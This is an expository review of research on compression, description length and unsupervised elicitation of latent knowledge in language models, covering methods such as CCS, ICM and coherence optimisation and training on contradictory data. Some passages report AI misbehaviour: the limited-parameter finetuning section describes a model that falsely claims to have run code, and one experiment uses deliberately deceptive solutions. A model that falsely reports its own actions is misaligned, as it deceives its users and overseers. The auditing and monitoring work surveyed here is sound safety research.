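None of these lengths includes the search that found the program or update. Training with 13 parameters took about 90,000 graded attempts, and the researchers also tried seven learning rates. Knowledge from the search may have ended up in the model without being counted.

But the update can't hold more than its own length. Whatever the search discovered, at most 208 bits of it remain in the 13 numbers, and picking the best of seven learning rates adds fewer than three. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. If an update takes C bits in a code fixed beforehand, and m training problems are drawn at random with n attempts at each, then with probability at least 1 − δ

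true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

The formula depends on the length of the update but not on how anyone found it. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems, a large n and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is about 0.10, so accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at most about ten points lower than on the training problems. For a three-million-parameter adapter at 16 bits per parameter, the subtracted term is about 47, which makes the guarantee worthless because accuracy can't be below zero.

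Zhu and colleagues deliberately exploit the free search by training a large adapter, training a tiny one to imitate it, and then rounding the tiny one's values. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary adapters in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. Very small updates therefore also work outside mathematics, at least when a more capable teacher guides the search.

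A program's length doesn't include the effort of finding it, and that omission matters more when predicting what people will manage to do with a model. A 128-bit password is short, but nobody can guess it. A program of a few hundred bits could likewise surface a dangerous skill and still be hard to find for someone without good training data or a way to grade attempts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I(T_δ; θ) to judge whether releasing a model's weights makes an unsafe task easier. That judgement would require an estimate of the search effort as well as C(T_δ), which is unknown.

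### A skill or a tendency

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to behaviour. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a random fraction of an adapter's parameters, then divide the result by the full adapter's result. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need a smaller fraction of the parameters to learn to show it openly.

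One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters recovered 64% of the full effect for the false claims about code and none of it for the other two behaviours. The fraction has to be in the right range, usually between 3% and 25%, because the model learns nothing with too few parameters and can learn any of the behaviours with all of them. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other techniques in a realistic audit, and an auditor must still guess roughly what behaviour to train for.

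The control experiments also show that the size of an update measures how far a behavior is from what the model would normally do. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and training 5% of the adapter was enough to make it do so openly. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. A model of this kind can almost certainly write Greek already, so the larger update doesn't mean that it was learning the language.

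## Finding labels by their compressibility

Fine-tuning, short programs and small updates all require someone who knows which answers are right. For questions that nobody can settle, researchers have tried searching for the set of labels that takes the fewest bits to encode, rather than measuring the bits needed for a given set. They hope that a model can predict true labels from one another more easily than false ones.

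### Probes trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the forerunner of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS trains a probe without labels, using logical consistency instead of code length.

1. Write each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions.
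2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to output probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two versions are true, by minimising [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement.

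CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on true labels averaged 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups is the true one, so the researchers reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

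A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, but they are opposite in many other ways too. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any split of the questions into two groups, some probe that reports only the split has the lowest possible loss. To show that this happens in practice, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. When the text instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

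Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most salient in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) defines a salient feature as a direction along which the activations vary a lot. Principal component analysis (PCA), which simply finds the direction of greatest variation, did about as well as CCS, which suggests that the consistency loss contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues also expect future methods to have trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know, which is the human simulator problem again.

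### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that an arbitrary split is unlikely to meet. In their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a pretrained model has to be able to infer each label from all the others. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the mutual predictability is

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

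To compute one term, the researchers put the other examples and their labels in the prompt and record the probability the model gives label yᵢ.

Of four example statements, one says that honesty is more harmless than lying, another says that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the other two say the opposite. If the first two are labelled true and the others false, every label follows from the same idea of harmlessness, so each is easy to predict. Labelling honesty and cheating as the harmless options is logically consistent, but no familiar idea connects those labels.

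Labelling everything "true" would also make every label predictable. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty I(D), the number of contradictions between pairs of labels, which gives the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D),

with α set between 20 and 50. The contradictions are simple ones. Two solutions with different final answers can't both be right, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A. Without this penalty, the search on one dataset almost always ended with the same label everywhere.

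A thousand yes/no labels can be combined in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, so ICM searches step by step.

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers likeliest in view of the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. Early in the search, this helps it escape from a bad start.
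5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

On average, each example took two to four attempts. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. The tasks were to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions, judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a user (Alpaca). They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

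| Task | Untrained model | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdsourced labels) |

They also chose a task at which models are much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. It reached 79.7% accuracy with ICM's labels and 80.5% with correct labels. Five human annotators reached about 60%, so human labels would have held the model back.

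In a control experiment, the researchers randomly corrupted correct labels until they were as inaccurate as ICM's. ICM's labels still always produced better results. The researchers suspect that this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes follow a pattern, and a mistake that fits the pattern takes few bits to encode, so the search would leave it uncorrected.

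ICM's accuracy stayed at chance when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked only which of two poems was better. A rule this simple should be easy to infer from a few dozen labelled pairs, so the "sun" labelling may well have a high score. But the search builds on the model's own guesses about good poetry, and those guesses don't lead it to this labelling.

In the most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant. They first had the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet compare 5,000 pairs of replies, using a faster version of ICM that fine-tunes the model on part of the labels and relabels the rest. They then trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did as well as one based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety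 and lower on mathematics and code. However, reward models trained on 5,000 human labels were better on average than those trained with ICM. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe an earlier assistant, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, that outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

### How much the search contributes

Much simpler methods do nearly as well. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, showed models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained model and a model prompted with many correct labels. Random labels can't convey what is true, but the examples show the model what kind of question it must answer and how. So part of what looks like newly surfaced knowledge is familiarity with the format.

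They then tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples for the next, and they removed contradictions after each round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap without calculating mutual predictability. Bootstrapping may still raise mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones.

The TruthfulQA result needs a correction because, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency check on this dataset used the correct labels to decide which answers belonged together. One question asks for the largest city in Europe that isn't a seat of national government. The wrong answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all had to get the same label, so a model that labelled one as wrong had to label the other three as wrong too. This leak matters because TruthfulQA is the task on which popular belief and truth differ most.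 The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, since bootstrapping without any consistency check also moved closer to the accuracy of correct labels with every round.

Their attempts to run ICM itself went badly. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Someone with correct labels could have stopped the search at its peak, but the method is meant for people without them. The parity with correct labels also depended on small datasets. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved results by roughly ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Large datasets probably teach the model something new, which searching its existing knowledge can't do.

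### Coherence as a code length

Why should predictable labels be true? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where each probability comes from the model after it has seen the earlier answers, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. This is the prequential code length with a minus sign, and the pretrained model is what sender and receiver share at the start. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest joint description.

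Their example concerns someone's taste in sauces. The table gives the model's probability for each combination.

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise on both has a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74 bits, while mustard with ketchup has log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51 bits. Mayonnaise is therefore the most coherent choice, even though it is less likely than mustard or ketchup for either food alone.

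The example also shows that maximising coherence can lower accuracy even when a model's probabilities are perfect, a weakness the example's inventors don't discuss. Mayonnaise on both is the combination most likely to be entirely right, but each of its answers is right only 30% of the time, compared with 35% for mustard on the burger and 35% for ketchup on the fries. Qiu and colleagues measure accuracy by the number of right answers, so the less coherent pair, mustard and ketchup, would score higher on average.

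ICM scores labels slightly differently, because it predicts each label from all the others and not only from the earlier ones. Anyone who puts mayonnaise on their fries also puts it on their burger, and vice versa, so that pair scores 0. Mustard with ketchup scores −2. Now suppose that only one person in a hundred likes mayonnaise, and the other four combinations are equally likely. The coherence of the mayonnaise pair drops to −6.6 bits, well below the others at about −2, but its mutual predictability is still 0. ICM can therefore give the best score to a scheme to which the model assigns a very low probability, as long as its parts imply one another. The difference matters less for large datasets, where the first few labels are a small part of the total.

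Searching directly for the most coherent answers is impractical, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one answer at a time given all the others. They can also make the sampling favour likely answers more strongly as it runs. This lets them relate several existing methods to coherence. Bootstrapping draws each answer once, without revising it. In debate, two copies of a model argue for and against a claim. This amounts to Gibbs sampling with two items if the debaters take turns rewriting their arguments in reply to each other. But a debate still needs a judge, because a coherent pair of opposing arguments doesn't show which side is right.

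### What the accuracy bound guarantees

Qiu and colleagues also prove a bound that resembles the guarantee for tiny updates. Suppose N questions, drawn at random, have trusted labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of a set of answers on all questions differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 trusted labels and 95% confidence, a set of answers that takes 100 bits to encode has a gap of at most 0.32. If it agrees with 95% of the trusted labels, at least 63% of all its answers are right. For a set that takes 5,000 bits, the formula gives 2.24, which guarantees nothing because accuracies can't differ by more than 1. The guarantee disappears at just under 1,000 bits, which is a strict limit because the code length covers every answer in the set, including unchecked ones. For 10,000 yes/no questions, 5,000 bits is only half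 a bit per answer.

The bound requires trusted labels, and researchers who have them can often get a better guarantee without it. If they find their answers by an unsupervised search and only then compare them with 1,000 trusted labels, a standard bound for a single set of answers fixed in advance limits the gap to about 0.04, whatever the code length. Coherence improves the guarantee only when the trusted labels also influenced the choice of answers.

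A further theorem shows that the best worst-case guarantee comes from the model closest to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available, although such a model approximates human writing, including its common falsehoods. The theorem applies only when the allowed chance of failure is extremely small. For a 100-bit set of answers, it would have to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The researchers stress that the model with the best guarantee may not give the best results, and they haven't compared their method with others.

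### What coherence did in practice

In one experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was tested on mathematics far beyond its ability. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems, and also solutions designed to be wrong but convincing. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it read each one separately. However, seeing the other solutions in a group improved its predictions of the honest solutions more than its predictions of the deceptive ones. The number of bits saved by reading solutions together therefore distinguished the honest solutions from the deceptive ones.

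A search for coherence would choose the group with the shortest total code, which may not be the one with the largest saving. Suppose that a deceptive group takes 1,000 bits when its members are encoded separately and 950 when they are encoded together, while an honest group takes 1,100 and 1,000 (invented figures). The honest group saves twice as much, but the search would choose the deceptive group because its total code is shorter. The deceptive solutions also came from a simple instruction, so a model trained to deceive might leave no such trace.

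Coherence raised accuracy in a test on school mathematics. Over 100 runs, 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy on 100 questions from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 questions not used in the sampling, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires correct labels. Early trials sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of poor answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the model's original distribution.

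Answers can also be coherent because they share a tone of voice, which makes them easier to predict whether or not they are correct. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer twelve scientific questions and four from people in distress, and ran 2,048 rounds of sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the tone of the emotional ones, until one about photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They say they picked a setup in which the effect was especially clear.

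The method could return a conspiracy theory if that theory's answers compress better than the true ones. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining has already made most false systems of belief unlikely, and that the truth only has to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. But being more coherent than average isn't enough. If the true answers take 200 bits, an average set 400 and a popular misconception 150, the search still returns the misconception.

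### Harder tests

The early successes used unusually favourable datasets, in which right and wrong answers were about equally common, every question had a definite answer, and nothing in the text was more prominent than correctness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapping on them. They used bootstrapping as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on simple labelled statements, here about which of two numbers is larger, and applies it to harder questions.

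In one test, Llama 3.1 8B received one correct and one incorrect solution to a mathematics problem and, as a distraction, a remark that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Most lost less than five points when exclamation marks and other punctuation were added to one solution, and less than two when its tense was changed. The loss seems to depend on how salient the distraction is. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a way of normalising activations to address this problem, but it made no appreciable difference here.

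The LIAR dataset of political statements has two uncorrelated sets of labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, all the methods produced labels for it. When the prompt was about factual correctness, all of them except ensembles of PCA probes still produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. Similarly, when the prompt was about whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

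Unbalanced data caused trouble in a more practical task, ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranks above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in real monitoring, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller one. Results were poor even with balanced data. In their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to salient features such as length. Imbalance had mixed effects in mathematics, where CCS and PCA did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but worse when every one was right.

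One experiment mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the opinions. None of the methods did this, and most were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Bootstrapping classified all the liberal opinions as correct. This labelling scores very well on code length, because one short rule predicts hundreds of labels.

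Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined the CCS loss with training on easy labelled examples, to try to exclude irrelevant properties. The other combined up to 256 probes, either random or from PCA, on the theory that at least some would point towards the truth. An ensemble of PCA probes avoided the political distraction on LIAR, but ensembles didn't help with the news comments, and neither remedy was reliable. They didn't test ICM, any method based on fine-tuning, or models that try to interfere with the search. Their most worrying point is that a failure would go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no correct labels to check against.

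### When the shortest labelling is the true one

In all these experiments, the most compressible labelling the search finds is usually the most salient one. A model needs few examples to learn a property it represents strongly, and can then encode the remaining labels in few bits. The wording of the question can change which property the search finds, as bootstrapping on the news comments showed, but the results on LIAR show that a clear question doesn't always lead it to the intended property.

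Searching for the most compressible labels finds the true ones when the model can already tell right answers from wrong ones and no other property divides the examples more predictably. It also helps if right and wrong answers are both common and every question has an answer. School mathematics meets these conditions well. Solutions can be wrong in many different ways, so no single alternative rule predicts which wrong solutions someone would accept.

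Popular misconceptions are a harder case, because "what most people believe" is a single rule that could label every question. The TruthfulQA results suggest that the method can still find the true labels rather than the popular ones, even allowing for the leak. But that benchmark covers known misconceptions, and web training data probably contains many corrections of them, whereas it contains none for a mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

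A few trusted labels can make the search pick the true labelling over popular belief if they are on questions where the popular answer is known to be wrong. Suppose the true labelling takes 200 bits and popular belief takes 150 (again invented figures), so the search picks popular belief when there are no trusted labels. If a model that follows popular belief gives each trusted label a probability of 0.01, each one adds about 6.6 bits to the popular labelling and almost nothing to the true one, so eight are enough to reverse the order. Trusted labels on questions where popular belief is right would not change the order, and in cases like the hidden theft of the diamond, those are the only labels people can supply.

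## Training on true and false answers

Whether a search for compressible labels finds the true ones depends on what the model learned in training, and training is itself a form of compression. If the training text gives both true and false answers to the same questions, it isn't obvious that the true ones compress better.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on contradictory mathematics to test the hypothesis that a model favors whichever set of answers takes fewer bits to describe. A correct rule such as a(b + c) = ab + ac is short and gives the answers to any number of problems. Random mistakes follow no rule, so each one takes extra bits to describe. If each mistake is chosen at random from ten options, recording 5,000 of them takes 5,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 16,600 bits. But a consistent false rule, such as a(b + c) =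 ab + c, is as short as the correct one. The hypothesis therefore predicts that models will favor correct answers over random errors, but not over answers that follow a consistent false rule.

The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong solution. For 3(2x + 5) − 4x, the correct solution ends in 2x + 15. A random error might change this to 2x + 11, while the false rule above always gives 2x + 5. The main models had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and later ones had up to 3.08 billion.

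The first version of the paper scored models by pair accuracy, the share of problems for which a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Pair accuracy rose with model size from 65% to 85% against random errors but stayed between 43% and 51% against coherent errors, which seemed to support the hypothesis.

### Why the pairwise score misleads

Suppose half of the solutions in a corpus are wrong and a model has learned only how often each solution occurs. The model does not use correctness to assign probabilities, but its pairwise score still depends on how many forms the errors take.

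| Wrong solutions | Correct solution | Each wrong solution | Pairwise result | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One form | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie | 50% |
| Ten equally common forms | 0.5 | 0.05 | Correct solution wins | 50% |

With ten forms of error, the correct solution takes 1 bit to encode and each wrong one takes 4.3. The original reasoning was therefore right that any particular random error takes more bits to encode than the correct solution. But the extra 3.3 bits only identify which error occurred, and the model still assigns a 50% probability to some error occurring.

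Krestnikov's later versions replace pair accuracy with the aggregate share:

share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + Σ p(wrong)],

where the sum runs over every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on these corpora, however many forms the errors take. This is the null value, the score to expect without any preference.

### What remained of the preference

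The table gives results for random errors, in percent. In the second corpus, correct and wrong solutions belong to different entries instead of appearing in pairs.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, main corpus | Aggregate share, main corpus | Aggregate share, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 50.2 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 57.6 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
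| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 59.4 |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine points above the null value, and its pair accuracy is 37 points above the null value. The smallest model is right in 72% of its comparisons, although it assigns less than a fifth of the probability to the correct solution.

The low shares don't show that small models prefer falsehood, because such models may just be bad at mathematics. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no errors. The model with 86 million parameters assigned 99.7% of the probability to the correct answers, but the one with 3.5 million assigned them only 64.1%. A small preference for truth could therefore go unnoticed in the smallest models.

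With a coherent false rule, each problem has only one wrong solution, so the probability of error isn't divided among several. Correct solutions scored 43.5% to 48.8% on the main corpus, depending on model size. Much of the shortfall below 50% came from length, because the false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average and a shorter text tends to have a higher probability, as there is less of it to predict. When both solutions had the same length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The first version had interpreted the scores below 50% as a sign that models might prefer the false rule because it was simpler.

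Frequency matters much more when errors are coherent than when they are random. When 60% of the solutions in the corpus contained coherent errors, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. With four solutions containing random errors for every correct one, the largest of the four models still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with 20% for a model that only matched frequencies.

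### Two failed tests of the mechanism

If compression caused the preference, making the false answers harder to compress should strengthen it. In one test, each wrong solution followed one of N false rules, picked at random for each problem. Recording the choice takes log₂ N bits per problem, so more rules mean a longer description. The table gives the results, in percent, for models with 3.5 million parameters.

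| Number of false rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 46.6 | 77.6 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Aggregate share | 47.9 | 47.8 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 38.7 |

Pair accuracy jumped between one rule and two, which the first version treated as its most revealing result. It rose because the model divided the probability of error among more alternatives. The total probability of the correct solution did not change between one rule and two, and it fell with more rules.

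The other test, a description-length ladder, used a single false rule with a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants, so each step made the rule longer without making it random. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% with the smallest table to 71.8% with the largest, as the hypothesis predicts. Against all 18 answers that the error generator could produce, its share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table sizes. Longer tables were harder to learn, so the models spread their probability over more false answers, but they didn't assign more to the correct one.

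The shortest rule on the ladder is also an exception to the main result on coherent errors, because the correct answer scored above 50% against it at every model size even though it is a single consistent rule. Krestnikov does not establish which properties of a false rule determine the outcome.

Measuring compressibility directly didn't support the hypothesis. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher where an ordinary file compressor shrank the correct solutions more than the wrong ones. However, adding false rules makes the wrong solutions more varied, which raises both pair accuracy and the compressor's advantage on correct solutions. When Krestnikov used the aggregate share for the multi-rule conditions, the relationship was negative, though five data points are too few to establish a reversal.

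### Errors the model can predict

Another experiment used multiplication problems and varied how easily a model could predict the error in a wrong answer. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus an offset. In three of the six conditions, the offset came from a fixed table of ten offsets, and one, two or three last digits of numbers in the problem determined which offset was used. On new problems, the null value was between 50% and 51.3%.

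| What determines the wrong answer | Share, 474 million parameters (%) | Share, 3.08 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Three last digits | 48.8 | not run |
| Two last digits | 49.2 | not run |
| One last digit | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| One rule for all problems | 49.9 | 49.3 |

When a formula using all the numbers determined every wrong answer, no model learned the pattern, and the correct answer did as well as it did against random errors. This condition drew on a larger set of wrong answers than the table of ten. When one digit determined the offset, the models partly learned the pattern, and the correct answer fell below the null value. The predictability of the errors therefore seems to matter more than the length of the rule that produces them.

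The low figure of 43.4% may reflect confusion rather than a preference for the false pattern. In a direct comparison with the wrong answer that the digit indicated, the correct answer still had about 64% of the probability. Together, the figures imply that roughly 43% of the probability went to the correct answer, 24% to that wrong answer and a third to other wrong answers. A model that had fully learned the pattern and matched frequencies would give the correct answer and that wrong answer 50% each. Krestnikov kept only the ratios between probabilities, which aren't enough to tell whether the model was confused. The corpora also contained different problems, which could also have affected the figure.

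### From mathematics to Wikipedia

To test ordinary text, Krestnikov altered the names, places, dates and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. A coherent corruption applied the same substitutions everywhere, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". A random corruption replaced each item independently with another of the same type.

Models preferred the true paragraph to one with coherent substitutions in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not favor the truth over a consistent set of falsehoods. They preferred it to one with random substitutions in 69.5% to 71.5% of pairs. This is no evidence of a preference for truth, although the first version presented it as a successful transfer of the effect. A typical paragraph had eight altered items, each with many possible replacements, so a model that only matched frequencies would have preferred the true paragraph in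 nearly every pair.

The aggregate share doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can list every false version of such a paragraph. Even altering a single item produced about 2,800 false versions. A model trained only on the original text gave the true version 5.6% of the combined probability, although an ideal measure would have given it nearly 100%. The aggregate share works only when the possible errors are few enough to list and the model is good enough to rule them out.

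### What the paper withdrew

The current version withdraws the original argument's central claim, that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false answers. It also withdraws the claims that coherent errors push models below chance and that models of every size prefer the truth. It still reports that models mostly fail to filter out a coherent false rule, and that sufficiently capable models modestly prefer correct answers to unpredictable errors. That preference may depend on network design. A Qwen3-style model with 418 million parameters scored 56.8% on new problems, but a GPT-2-style model of nearly the same size scored 51.2%, too close to the null value to count as a preference.

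The remaining preference is hard to attribute to compression. If half of the solutions in a corpus are wrong, a model that gives wrong solutions half the probability produces the shortest code. Giving correct solutions 59% of the probability adds at least 0.024 bits per solution. Counting the length of the model changes little, because "half the time, something else" is a very short addition to the correct rule. The preference probably comes instead from what is easy for networks to learn, which also depends on the amount of data.

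A coherent false rule and the correct rule came out about equal when they were equally common, so the surviving results don't support the claim that compression favours consistency over truth. Consistency only removed the disadvantage that unpredictable errors had.

### Scattered errors and shared ones

Models can still be more accurate than their training text. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts by simulated experts on a fictional world. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts, the model's most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. When the model sampled answers according to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert. *Transcendence* (2024) had proved a similar result for a single source that errs at random.

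In these cases the improvement comes from always choosing the most likely answer. The correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one, even if there are more wrong answers in total. This probably explains part of another result from Krestnikov, in which models with 86 million parameters wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most likely next token. Models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors.

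People who hold a popular misconception make the same error, rather than scattering across many. Suppose 40% of texts about the menstrual cycles of women who live together are right and 60% are wrong. If the wrong texts are evenly divided among ten false claims, each appears in 6% of texts, and the most likely answer is true. If the wrong texts all say the cycles synchronize, the most likely answer is false. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, and suggest that models can still do well if experts write more about their own subjects.

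Results from larger models are consistent with this. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared public benchmark scores for 63 models that had only been pretrained. Across eight Pythia models, TruthfulQA scores fell almost in step as scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense text completion, rose. The loss fell smoothly as model size increased. The original TruthfulQA study had a similar result. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million, according to *Think Before You Lie* (2026).

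In most of Amin's model families, the relationship turned positive above a certain size, which ranged from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters. The turning point for Pythia is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The Phi and Qwen3 families, which had more carefully selected training data, showed no decline. Better data may be the reason, but the families also differ in other ways.

Truthfulness can also vary within a single training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of OLMo3 and Apertus models on 277 claims about common misconceptions and 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Each prompt began with examples that were obviously true or obviously false, so the examples fitted both "is true" and "sounds true". During pretraining, the models repeatedly switched between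 these two criteria, although their loss and their scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable. Steadily improving compression therefore did not make the models steadily better at telling truth from plausibility.

Evidence on finished assistants is weaker. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini were wrong about 44.8% of 28 statements on autism, compared with 36.2% for 178 people in Spain. These averages are doubtful, because the study's results for individual statements imply that people were wrong only about 24% of the time. Someone who accepted all ten facts and rejected all 18 myths would agree with 36% of the statements, so the study may have averaged agreement instead of error. More usefully, it found that the models did best on widely debunked myths, such as that screen use causes autism,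 and worse on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives.

### When tracking truth saves bits

Representing truth can still help a model compress text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if errors were independent. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the next statement better.

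They trained small networks on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. If a share ρ of the pairs is correct and there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is saves

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second answer. The saving is one bit when half the pairs are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The networks first memorised the facts and later developed activations from which a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones.

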